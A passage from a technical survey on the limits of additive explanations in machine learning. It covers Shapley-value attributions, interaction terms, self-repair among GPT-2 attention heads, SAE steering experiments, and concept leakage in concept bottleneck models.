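On the logit scale, the interaction is 2 + 1 + 1 − 4 = 0. On the probability scale, it is 0.88 − 0.27 − 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.36. A concept adds 25 percentage points if it is the first to appear and 61 if it is the second. Both descriptions are correct, so an explanation has to specify which scale it uses.

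Larger weights make the contrast more extreme. With a constant of −15 and contributions of +10, the probability is about 0.007 with one concept and 0.993 with both. A doctor looking at the probabilities would see an AND rule, although the logit is additive. An additive logit can't produce exclusive OR, because the first concept would have to raise the logit when the second is absent and lower it when the second is present, and one weight can't do both. No increasing change of scale can remove an interaction that reverses the direction of a concept's effect.

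Other interactions disappear on the right scale. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) describes a method that looks for a transformation of the output under which contributions add. In one case it discusses, the value of a set of features is the product of (1 + β) over the set, minus 1. If two features have β values of 1 and 2, they are worth 1 and 2 separately but 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 together. Taking log(1 + value) turns this into log 2 + log 3 = log 6, with no interaction. The drawback is that the contributions now add up to a transformed score, which may be hard to interpret.

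The scale matters again when an explanation method "removes" a concept by averaging over its possible values. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which the logit is equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average logit is 2, but averaging the two probabilities and converting the result back to a logit gives 1.05. Two programs could therefore explain the same loan refusal with different numbers just because one averages logits and the other averages probabilities.

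### How Shapley values divide an interaction

Shapley values, which ConceptSHAP used to divide up a completeness score, can also divide up a single decision. Each concept's share is the effect of adding it on the output, averaged over every order in which the concepts can be added. Enouen and Liu (2025) explain in *INSTASHAP* that, in functional ANOVA terms, a concept gets its whole main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, applies the same rule to a model's input features.

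Suppose an image contains both concepts and the baseline contains neither. Under the AND rule, the first concept added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each gets 1/2 when averaged over both orders. Under exclusive OR, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes −1, so each gets 0. These zeros add up to the right total, because the output is 0 both at the baseline and for this image. But a reader would conclude that neither concept matters, even though removing either one would change the output from 0 to 1.

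*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) has a similar example with effects of +2 and −2, and notes that averaging their absolute values would give 2 instead of 0. This would show that there were effects, but the contributions would no longer add up to the output.

The AND result is more misleading because it looks reasonable. A model that computes c₁/2 + c₂/2 would give the same Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2. But if the doctor found that the border was actually regular, the additive model's output would fall by 1/2, while the AND model's would fall by 1. If ten concepts must all be present, each gets 1/10, even though removing any one reduces the output from 1 to 0.

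An interaction can also make unequal influences look equal. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of the function X₁ + 2X₂X₃, with independent features that average zero, evaluated at an input where each equals 1. All three features get the same attribution, though changing X₂ or X₃ would have twice the impact of changing X₁.

The division also depends on the baseline. If "absent" means "averaged over the data" instead of "set to zero", each concept in the balanced AND case gets 3/8, which is its main effect of 1/4 plus half of the 1/4 interaction. The two shares add up to 3/4, the difference between this image's output and the average output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the problem goes beyond the choice of baseline, and that Shapley values are conceptually limited for non-additive models even when the features are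 independent.

### When additive attributions work

A generalized additive model, or GAM, adds up a separate function of each feature, and these functions can be curved. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) proved that if a model has this form, SHAP recovers the functions up to a constant. This holds even when the features are correlated, provided SHAP replaces features independently of one another.

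They also showed that the Shapley values for one input are not enough to tell whether the model has this form. Plotting a feature's Shapley values against the feature's value for many inputs is more informative. In an additive model, the points lie on a single curve because the attribution depends only on that value. If the feature interacts with others, inputs with the same value can get different attributions, so the points scatter.

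Enouen and Liu proved a stricter result, that SHAP with realistic replacement values can reliably settle any hypothesis about a class of models if and only if those models have no interactions. They count redundancy, where correlated features carry some of the same information, as an interaction.

One suggested check is to train an additive model on the same task and to be wary of SHAP if the additive model does much worse than the original. On photographs of 200 bird species, a standard network was right 65.0 percent of the time, while a version that added up separate contributions from small image patches was right only 33.2 percent of the time. Letting neighboring patches interact in 3 × 3 blocks raised this to 46.8 percent.

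The check is better at detecting a problem than at ruling one out. The AND rule passes it perfectly, even though its concepts interact, because the additive sum gave the right answer in every case. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that a failure isn't conclusive either, since poor training of the additive model could also cause it.

Weighted sums can still classify birds, despite the bird result. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model used a weighted sum of 112 named attributes to classify about 80 percent of the same kind of photographs correctly. The networks differ, so the accuracies aren't directly comparable. But much of the interaction between patches may help the network recognize a wing or a beak, and adding up the recognized attributes may then work fairly well.

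Warnings about additive explanations are older than these theorems. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict who survived the Titanic. It gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96 percent chance. Several additive methods then explained that one prediction:

| Method | Age | Sex | Ticket class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.16 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
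| SHAP | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| Adding sex, then class, then age | 0.81 | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Adding sex, then age, then class | 0.27 | −0.19 | 0.48 |

LIME fits a linear model to made-up passengers similar to the boy. Its numbers are measures of relative importance, so their sizes need not match the others. The last two rows are the clearest evidence of an interaction. Second class counted slightly against the boy before the calculation included his age and strongly in his favor afterward, because the model had learned that children in second class usually survived.

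Gosiewska and Biecek then searched for interactions in 5,600 explanations, covering 28 datasets and four kinds of model. They reported interactions in about 71 percent of the explanations, but the counts in their tables come to about 36 percent. One of the four kinds of model was additive by construction, yet about 15 percent of its explanations still showed interactions. They attribute this to correlations in the data. The output scale may also have contributed, because a model that adds logits can show interactions in its probabilities. The benchmark is reasonable evidence that interactions are common in such models, but not that most additive explanations are misleading.

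Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) used a better standard of comparison in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* They generated 2,000 formulas whose true contributions they could calculate. If a formula contained a joint term for two features, they compared that term with the total the method gave to both, so a method wasn't penalized for dividing the term arbitrarily. SHAP did best, but all the methods became less accurate as the formulas gained more interactions and interactions among more features. The methods therefore got the totals wrong, not just the division of credit between features.

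### Adding terms for pairs

The obvious remedy is to include the interactions in the explanation:

logit = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₁₂c₁c₂

For concepts that are either 0 or 1, w₁₂ is exactly the pairwise interaction. AND becomes c₁c₂, and exclusive OR becomes c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂. Adding a few such terms can be enough to match a neural network's accuracy. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, Enouen and Liu's additive model had an error of 17.4 percent of the variance, compared with 6.6 percent for a neural network. Adding some interaction terms reduced the additive model's error to 6.2 percent. For example, the hour of the day matters differently on workdays and weekends, which a reader can see in one chart.

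The number of possible terms grows quickly. Ten concepts form 45 pairs, and the 112 bird attributes form 6,216. Ferrere and colleagues explained the output of a network that recognized handwritten digits. The main effects alone took 674 terms and accounted for 54 percent of the variance. With 2,500 terms they reached 77 percent, and with 10,000, which is more than anyone will read, they reached 86 percent.

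Fitting interaction terms also takes more data. If two independent concepts are each present in 5 percent of images, both are present in 1 image out of 400, and three such concepts coincide in 1 out of 8,000. Bordt and von Luxburg tested how well they could estimate interactions in a multidimensional checkerboard pattern. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it would have taken an impractical number of samples. With too few samples, the estimates also showed simpler interactions that weren't there.

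With language models, a further problem is that every sample requires a run of the model. *SPEX* (2025) reports that there were often too few samples to fit models with third- and fourth-order terms well. Its own method reduces the work by assuming that few interactions matter, but *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) notes that it still needs tens of thousands of runs. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many because it relies on the fact that when several words interact, smaller groups of those words usually do too.

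Pairwise terms also make the individual weights harder to interpret. With scores of 0 and 1, the AND rule is c₁c₂, and each concept has a weight of zero on its own. Now subtract 1/2 from each score, so that zero means "average" and not "absent". The same rule becomes

1/4 + ½(c₁ − ½) + ½(c₂ − ½) + (c₁ − ½)(c₂ − ½)

and each concept has a weight of 1/2. The model hasn't changed. Functional ANOVA settles the matter by requiring that an interaction term contain nothing that the main effects could have captured, which gives the second version for balanced, independent concepts. Ferrere and colleagues show that even this rule leaves several possible answers when some combinations of features never occur.

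### Interaction indices

Shapley values are appealing because they are the only attributions that satisfy a short list of axioms. For example, features with identical roles must get equal credit, and the credits must add up to the total. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that these axioms no longer determine a unique attribution once pairs of features can also receive credit. Researchers have added different axioms to restore uniqueness, and so have obtained different indices.

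Shapley values are also the weights of the additive function that best fits the model's outputs for all subsets of features, under a particular weighting of the subsets and with the total fixed. Faith-Shap fits a function in the same way but adds terms for pairs of features, and for larger groups if the user wants them.

A rule that requires three concepts to be present shows how much the choice of index matters. Here is the credit each index gives when all three are present, if the explanation may include pairs but not the triple:

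| Index | Each concept | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (no pairs) | 1/3 | none | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley interaction index assigns credits that add up to more than the output. Shapley–Taylor assigns all the credit to the pairs, although no pair is sufficient. Faith-Shap gives the closest fit, but a reader could easily take −1/6 to mean that asymmetry counts against melanoma. The negative value corrects for the pairs, which alone add up to 1.5. These problems all come from describing a three-way interaction with pairs, and they would disappear if the explanation could include the triple.

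Even a correct pairwise value can be ambiguous. Oh compares an OR rule when both concepts are present with an AND rule when only the first is. Each concept is present in half of the background data, and the method averages over any concept whose value it leaves out. The interactions are

OR: 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25

AND: 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25

In the first case, each concept makes the other unnecessary. In the second case, the first concept has no effect because the other is absent. A doctor might respond differently to "either sign would have been enough" and "this sign didn't count because the border was regular".

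Oh therefore computes what a feature does on its own, what it does in context, and what the remaining features do without it, and uses the results to label the feature as, for example, "redundant" or "gated". In tests on trained models, the sign and size of interaction values never distinguished redundant features from gated ones, while Oh's labels were right about three-quarters of the time for each. On four real datasets, 45 to 57 percent of the pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels.

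### Grouping the concepts that interact

Another way to keep an explanation short is to give interacting concepts one joint contribution. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, do this with a method called iSHAP, which divides the features into groups by minimizing

(output − sum of the groups' separate values)² + λ × number of pairs inside groups

For the AND rule, with both concepts absent as the baseline, each concept contributes 0 by itself. Keeping them separate leaves an error of 1. Joining them removes that error but adds a penalty of λ for the one pair, so the method joins them whenever λ is less than 1.

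Xu and colleagues compare three explanations of a high forecast for bicycle rentals. SHAP counted winter toward high demand and the medium temperature against it, which seems backwards. An explanation that included every combination of the ten features had 751 nonzero terms. iSHAP found two groups of features that mattered: a warm, dry day for winter, and a Saturday with little wind.

There are 115,975 ways to divide ten features into groups, so iSHAP first tests which pairs interact and considers only groups that those pairs connect. A faster version repeatedly merges the two groups that improve the result most, but it may not find the best division. Each feature can belong to only one group, so if asymmetry interacts with the border and, separately, with color, iSHAP has to join all three or ignore one of the interactions. And once "asymmetry and irregular border" has a single contribution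 of 3, the reader can't tell what would happen if only the border were different.

### Curves in place of weights

Some departures from a weighted sum involve no interaction at all. In the earlier example of a feature with middling scores for melanomas and very high or very low scores for moles, the best weight could be zero even though the feature was informative. A GAM handles this by replacing each weight with a curve:

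logit = b + g₁(c₁) + g₂(c₂) + … + gₖ(cₖ)

*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) calls the curves shape functions and notes that they can be smoothing splines, polynomials or neural networks. Barbiero counts the neural version, which transforms each feature separately and then adds the results, as interpretable by construction. A concept bottleneck could use this version as its final step. The contributions still add up exactly, but the reader needs a graph for each concept, because the effect of raising a score by 0.1 now depends on where the score started.

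Replacing the weights with curves does not help the sum represent interactions. If a concept is either present or absent, its curve has only two points and is no more flexible than a weight, so the best GAM for exclusive OR is still the constant 1/2.

The model in *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) computes several candidate contributions for each feature and mixes them in proportions that depend on the other features, which allows interactions. A penalty discourages differences between the candidates. As the penalty grows, the candidates converge until the mixing no longer matters and each contribution depends only on its own feature. A designer can therefore choose how much interaction to allow and measure the effect on accuracy. The proof that the model becomes additive covers only the training examples, so a new patient's contributions might still depend on the other features.

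## How much concepts and components interact in trained networks

A weighted sum can't represent an interaction, but in practice this matters only if the concepts in trained networks interact strongly. The evidence is mixed. In one experiment, the effect of changing two concepts in a language model was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. In another, deleting eleven parts of a language model together did nearly twice as much damage as adding up the separate deletions predicted. The first experiment used named concepts, but the second, like most work on this question, studied neurons or attention heads. Such results suggest how concepts might interact but can't settle the question.

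### Steering two concepts at once

In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar and labeled each one for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations these sentences produced in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

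The SAE features looked well separated by the usual measures, since most of them helped to predict only one concept. Each concept, though, was usually spread over several features, and the performance of sparse probes generally leveled off at about ten features.

The researchers then steered the models. For each concept value, such as "science", they found the feature most correlated with it, set that feature to five times its highest normal activation, and let the rest of the model run. They used a probe on the final layer to measure how much each concept value's logit changed. Steering also affected the models' writing. For example, when steered toward science, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a girl born with a rare genetic disorder.

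One study tested for interactions by steering two features together, one for the concept being measured and one for an unrelated concept, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the highest activation. It compared the result with the sum of the two separate effects. R² was between 0.98 and 1.00 for both models and every SAE reported, even when the two concepts had a correlation of 0.9 in the SAE's training data.

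Some of this agreement was almost inevitable because one kind of SAE worked on the final layer, which the probe also reads. Steering two of its features adds two vectors to the activations, and a linear probe's response to two added vectors is the sum of its responses to each. The other SAEs worked on a middle layer, with half of the model's nonlinear layers between them and the probe, so the probe's linearity doesn't explain their near-perfect additivity.

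However, steering one feature often moved several concepts. Mueller and colleagues measured a feature's selectivity by dividing the size of its effect on its own concept by the total size of its effects on the values of the other concepts. (This differs from Canby and colleagues' selectivity, described earlier.) A score of 1 means that the unintended effects add up to the size of the intended one. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the SAE. At 0.25, the unintended effects add up to four times the intended one. That total covers seven to nine concept values, so a typical unintended effect would be about half the size of the intended one, which is still far from a feature that controls one concept. Choosing features by gradient instead of correlation produced larger effects and slightly lower selectivity.

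### Additive effects without a single meaning

It may seem odd that effects can add so well when the features are so unselective. Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Feature steered | Change in "science" logit | Change in "positive" logit |
|---|---|---|
| Science | +4 | +2 |
| Positive | +1 | +3 |
| Both | +5 | +5 |

Every effect here adds exactly, but turning up "science" also makes the text more positive. Additivity requires only that one feature's effect doesn't depend on the other feature, a property Mueller and colleagues call disjointness. A single feature can still affect several concepts. They distinguish disjointness from independence, where steering one concept leaves the others unchanged.

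A weighted sum of such features could mislead readers even if it correctly predicted the output for every combination of settings. Suppose turning up the invented lesion classifier's asymmetry feature also strengthens the network's signal for an irregular border. The feature's effect on the melanoma logit would then include part of the border's effect, so the weight labeled "asymmetry" would overstate the effect of asymmetry itself, even though it correctly measured the feature's effect.

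This is the most direct evidence here about named concepts, but the outcome was a probe's reading of a concept, not a decision. Two concepts could add perfectly in those readings but still interact when the model uses them, for instance if it recommended an article only when the text was both scientific and positive. The sentences were also much simpler than ordinary text, and there were only four concepts.

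### Concepts that need several features

Interactions can also arise within a single named concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and look for the SAE features that pick out that set. When they combine features, they use an AND rule, so an input counts as an example only if all the chosen features are active. They score the match with F1, which is high only if the rule finds most of the concept's examples and few others.

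One feature from a standard ReLU SAE identified photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, with an F1 of 0.446, while five features together reached 0.768. Each feature in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so a concept surrounded by other concepts needs several boundaries to separate it from them. In an artificial two-dimensional example of such a concept, seven features raised F1 from 0.405 to 0.887.

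The study covered 15 concepts, ten classes of photograph and five star ratings of Yelp reviews. With ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 did best with more than one feature. But for 12 of the 15, the best result overall came from a single feature of a Top-K SAE, which keeps only the k highest-scoring features on each input. Because a feature must be among those k to be active, its activation already depends on the other features, so the interaction still occurs, but inside the detector.

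In an additive explanation, the choice of concepts largely determines where this interaction goes. If "tench" requires five features at once, a sum over those features leaves out their interaction, while a sum that includes a single tench score might not need it. Zhang and colleagues compared AND rules with single features, not with weighted sums, so their results don't show that a linear probe on the five features would do badly. As the earlier AND example showed, a weighted sum with a threshold can give the right yes/no answer every time. The study is also about recognizing concepts, not how a model uses them in a decision.

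Two features can also have a joint meaning that their separate names don't convey. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature responded to forms of the word "add" and another to verbs about sorting. The words that activated both were "add", "insert" and "delete". A reader who saw two separate contributions under the original names would probably not guess this. Other pairs had no discernible joint meaning, even though they were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

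### Small groups of neurons

Additivity was good, but not nearly perfect, in an experiment on neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied groups of 12 neurons, small enough to test all 4,096 subsets of each group. The questions took two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with the values they took when the model was asked only for the main character. Across three small language models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, compared with none when 12 random neurons were replaced.

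Yavuz then predicted each subset's effect on the margin between the two answers by adding up the effects of its individual neurons. After scaling, the predictions had a median R² of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.84 in the three models. The scaling factors were 0.78 to 0.83, so a subset typically had about 80 percent of the effect that the sum predicted.

Yet only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons met the study's threshold for an interaction. The two results are compatible if many pairs interact slightly. For example, 12 neurons form 66 pairs. If their separate effects add up to 10 logits and their joint effect is 8, an average interaction of 0.03 logits per pair would explain the 2-logit difference. The study could not have detected interactions that small, because its threshold was at least three times the numerical noise, which was as high as 0.5 logits in some models. It may also have missed neurons that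 matter only in combination, because its selection favored neurons with strong individual effects.

The group of neurons with the most additive effects in the study was also the least informative. In a smaller model answering questions about capital cities, setting these 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27 percent, and their effects added almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on a roughly constant signal that, as far as Yavuz could tell, had nothing to do with the particular city. Additivity is therefore no evidence that a term in a sum stands for a concept.

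### Backup heads and self-repair

The largest departure from additivity comes from the three main heads and eight backup heads that help GPT-2-small complete the sentence about Mary and John. Gong and colleagues compared the effects of single and joint deletions on the margin between the two names, which is normally 2.57:

| Heads deleted | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
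| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Effects roughly add within each group, but the two groups interact. Their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects by 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Random groups of eleven heads were approximately additive, so attention heads do not generally interact strongly.

The process behind this is called self-repair. In the intact model, the three main heads directly add 2.52 to the margin, the backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads together subtract 0.77. When the main heads are removed, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39. These two gains replace most of the missing 2.52, so the margin falls only slightly. About half of the repair comes from heads outside the documented backups. Some of those heads may have been lowering the margin and then stopped, as Ahmad and colleagues found for neurons in other models.

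Gong and colleagues also deleted the main heads while holding the backups at their normal outputs, so the backups couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the response matters. The backups also respond gradually. When the researchers turned down the main heads in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output grew by about 4 percent at each step.

If each head's contribution were set to the effect of deleting that head alone, the eleven contributions would add up to 0.67 of the margin, about half of what the model loses when all eleven are deleted. The same could happen with named concepts if a lesion classifier relied on the border only when it couldn't detect asymmetry, but the experiment doesn't show that any classifier does this.

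### Why the results differ

One likely reason is how the parts are related. If two parts do the same job, deleting either has little effect and deleting both has a large one, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. If one part depends on another, the joint effect is smaller than the sum, because deleting one already disrupts the computation that needs both, and deleting the other adds little. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found this second pattern in GPT-2-small. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, and later heads use this information to favor the other name. In all 36 pairs of an earlier and a later head, the joint effect was smaller than the sum.

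Parts with unrelated functions should interact less, which fits the results for both the random heads and Mueller and colleagues' pairs of unrelated concepts. Similarly, in a lesion classifier, "asymmetry" would be more likely to interact with "uneven shape" than with "ruler".

But a part's apparent job doesn't reliably predict how much it interacts with other parts. Four of the backup heads behave much like the main heads, yet Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of them barely interact with the main heads (at most 0.02). Another backup head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the main heads were disabled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on an altered prompt, whereas Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

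An interaction can even reverse a group's effect. Earlier research had identified 26 of the model's 144 heads as the circuit for this task. Disabling the other 118 lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already disabled, so no single weight for those 118 heads could describe both cases. Because of this reversal, disabling all 144 heads lowered the margin less than disabling only the circuit (3.68 against 4.75).

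The size of the change also matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the model four times, with one component and the signals that bypass it each taking values from either the original prompt or the altered one. They put the four outputs into the usual interaction formula and proved that

|interaction| ≤ change in component × change in bypass × curvature

where curvature is the greatest rate at which the slope of the model's response changes over the range in question. If the later layers respond in a straight line, the interaction is zero however large the changes are.

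Researchers measured each attention head's effect twice, once by altering its output in a run on the original prompt and once by restoring its output in a run on the altered prompt. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two measures ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. When the altered prompt for the Mary-and-John task used entirely different names, the correlation was only 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. For one of the three main heads, restoring the output raised the margin by 2.58, while altering it lowered the margin by only 0.29.

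However, small changes can't explain Mueller and colleagues' result, because five times a feature's highest activation is a large change. If the effects still add at that strength, the later layers must respond almost linearly to the two features, at least as far as the probe can measure.

The choice of output can also create or remove an interaction. Suppose the correct answer leads by a margin of 3 logits, and changing either of two separate groups of neurons lowers the margin by 4. If changing both lowers it by 8, the groups don't interact in their effect on the margin. But changing either group alone flips the answer, so a researcher who only counted flips would call the groups redundant. This may partly explain Yavuz's results. Changing the full group of 12 neurons flipped the answer in 28 cases. Two non-overlapping subsets of that group could each flip it in 13 of the 15 cases with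 a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data, so the contrast is tentative.

Another approach is to search for parts that depend on each other less. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into many simple parts. They trained the split so that, for any input, removing any combination of the parts that the input doesn't need leaves the output nearly unchanged. The training includes combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible, which should expose backup parts that removing one part at a time would miss. The parts add up to the model's weights, but the training doesn't require the effects of the needed parts to add up, and those effects still pass through the model's nonlinear layers.

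### How context changes an interaction

Two parts of an input may interact strongly in one context and weakly in another. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the interaction between pairs of input parts, such as image patches, while m other parts were visible and the rest were hidden. They call m the order of the interaction. (This is different from a three-way interaction, where "three" counts the parts that interact.)

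In networks for images, text, 3D shapes and tables, interactions were typically strong when less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the other parts were visible, and much weaker when about half were. Deng and colleagues explain this by the number of possible contexts. With 20 other parts, there is one way to show none, one way to show all, and 184,756 ways to show ten. If these contexts push the network's weights in different directions during training, their effects largely cancel. Under the paper's assumptions, the learning signal shrinks with the square root of the number of contexts.

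Here that would mean dividing the signal by about 430, and the predicted dip would be even deeper with more parts. To match real networks, Deng and colleagues replaced the number of parts with a much smaller "effective" number, so the theory explains the shape of the pattern better than its depth. Cancellation could also affect the measurements, because the interaction at each order is an average over contexts. Large positive and negative interactions in half-hidden images could average out to almost nothing.

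These results are for image patches and words, and named concepts such as asymmetry and border may not follow the same curve. The results still suggest testing two concepts in the context that the explanation is about. For a patient's lesion, this means changing the two concepts and leaving the rest of the photograph alone. Shapley interaction values instead average over contexts of every size, including many partly hidden images that no doctor would show the classifier.

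## When a concept score carries more than its name says

Even if the concepts combine additively and each weight predicts exactly what happens when its score changes, a sum can mislead because of what is in the scores. Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to tell two species apart, and every animal of both species is spotted. The model's "spotted" score is 0.9 for species A and 0.6 for species B. Its final step computes

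logit of A = 20 × (spotted − 0.75)

The logit is +3 for animals of species A and −3 for animals of species B, so the model gives species A a probability of 95 percent in the first case and 5 percent in the second. It classifies every animal correctly. Its explanation attributes each decision entirely to spots, although spots can't distinguish two species that both have them.

This is concept leakage, which occurs when a concept score carries information about the label, or about other concepts, that the true concept value does not. Several of the checks described so far would miss it, because the arithmetic is exact, the model uses the score, and the detector is right every time if any score above 0.5 counts as "spotted".

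A user might discover the problem by correcting a concept score. If an animal of species B has a "spotted" score of 0.6, a user who knows that it is certainly spotted could set the score to 1. The logit would jump from −3 to +5, and the model would assign 99 percent probability to the wrong species even though the correction was accurate.

### Why training rewards leakage

Koh and colleagues described three ways to train a bottleneck model, and they differ in how much leakage they encourage:

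- In independent training, the detectors learn from human concept labels, and the final step separately learns to predict the label from the true concept values.
- In sequential training, the detectors learn first, and the final step then learns from their scores.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimizing label error + λ × concept error, where the designer chooses λ.

Joint training rewards leakage from the concept detectors. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If both species score 0.9 for spots, the concept error is 0.105, and the final step can only guess the species, which gives a label error of 0.693. Lowering species B's score to 0.6 raises the average concept error to 0.308 but cuts the label error to 0.049. The total error falls if λ, the weight on concept error, is below about 3.2.

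With a larger λ, this particular leak no longer lowers the total loss, but a smaller difference in scores can leak just as much. If the two species score 0.99 and 0.97, the formula 300 × (spotted − 0.98) gives the same logits of +3 and −3. Compared with giving both species 0.99, this adds only 0.010 to the concept error, so the leak lowers the total loss for any λ up to about 63.

Sequential training doesn't reward the detectors for leaking, but the final step can still use any difference in their scores that helps predict the species. Suppose species B has fainter spots than species A. A detector trained only to find spots would then tend to give species B lower scores, and the final step would learn to treat a lower score as evidence for species B. The score does reflect how clearly the spots show, which is a real property of them. But a biologist who read "spots" in the explanation would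 check whether the animal had any, which wouldn't tell the two species apart because both have them.

Independent training avoids the problem in this example. The final step receives a value of 1 for both species, so giving weight to spots would not help distinguish them, and its choice between the two is no better than chance.

### The first experiments

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to one concept. They used the knee x-rays and ten clinical concepts from the original bottleneck paper, and compared each one-concept model with a predictor that received the concept's true value. A single sign shouldn't reveal much about the severity of arthritis. These are the typical errors in the grade for two of the ten concepts, and for all ten together:

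| Training | First concept only | Tenth concept only | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, the tenth concept's score alone predicted the grade almost as well as all ten scores together. The concept's true value was nearly the least informative of the ten, so most of the information in its score must have been about something else. Attributing the grade to that concept would have been medically worthless as an explanation, even though the arithmetic was correct.

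Margeloiu and colleagues judged that the sequential and independent models did about as well as the true values, and suggested that independent training might be the only safe option. But in their results, the sequential models beat the true value on nine concepts and tied on the other, which hints at some leakage in those models too.

They also measured how closely each bird classifier's concept importances followed those of a model that used the true concept values. The R² was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one.

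Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) then showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training leaks information. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, trained detectors for "is a 4" and "is a 5", and froze them. They trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two detector scores. Since neither concept was ever present, the true values were useless and accuracy should have been 50 percent, but it was 69 percent.

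A detector's score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it also contains some information about where the image lies among the others. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most. That position alone could be used to distinguish odd digits from even ones 86 percent of the time.

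In another test, each example had two input numbers and belonged to one of three concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5 percent accuracy. The detectors' scores reached 95.9 percent, close to the 99.3 percent that a network reached from the inputs directly, because the detectors had barely transformed the data. When Mahinpei and colleagues squeezed the scores into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5 percent, although the concepts hadn't changed. A bottleneck's accuracy can therefore depend as much on how its designer built the detectors as on the concepts.

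Leakage got worse when a concept was missing. The label in this experiment was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model's named concepts covered only the first two. If you know only the true signs of those two, you know the answer when they agree and have to guess when they differ, so you can't be right more than 75 percent of the time. The jointly trained model was right more than 90 percent of the time. Its scores for the first two numbers also predicted the sign of the third, with an AUC of about 0.75.

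The researchers tried two remedies, and neither was enough. The first gave the model an extra, unnamed unit to hold the missing concept, but the unit learned it in some runs and not in others. The second made the scores uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still determine each other. For example, if x is equally often −1, 0 and 1, then x² is uncorrelated with x, yet x determines it completely. In both experiments, the importance of the concepts in the trained model differed from their importance in the rule that generated the labels.

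### Yes/no scores and unnamed side channels

If the final step receives only "yes" or "no", both spotted species look the same to it and the leak is gone. A yes/no score that is always correct can't leak at all, because it is identical to the true concept value. Anything it leaks must be in its mistakes, which ordinary accuracy tests can count. (A large set of yes/no answers can still predict a label well even if the concepts are meaningless, but that is a problem with the concepts and not with the scores.)

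Restricting concepts to yes/no values lowers accuracy. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives two reasons for this and a remedy for each. Its running example is a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. A leaky model can score fur slightly higher than tail for cats and slightly lower for dogs, and the final step then compares the two scores. In a weighted sum, this could appear as a positive weight on fur and a negative weight on tail, so the explanation would treat having a tail as evidence against "cat".

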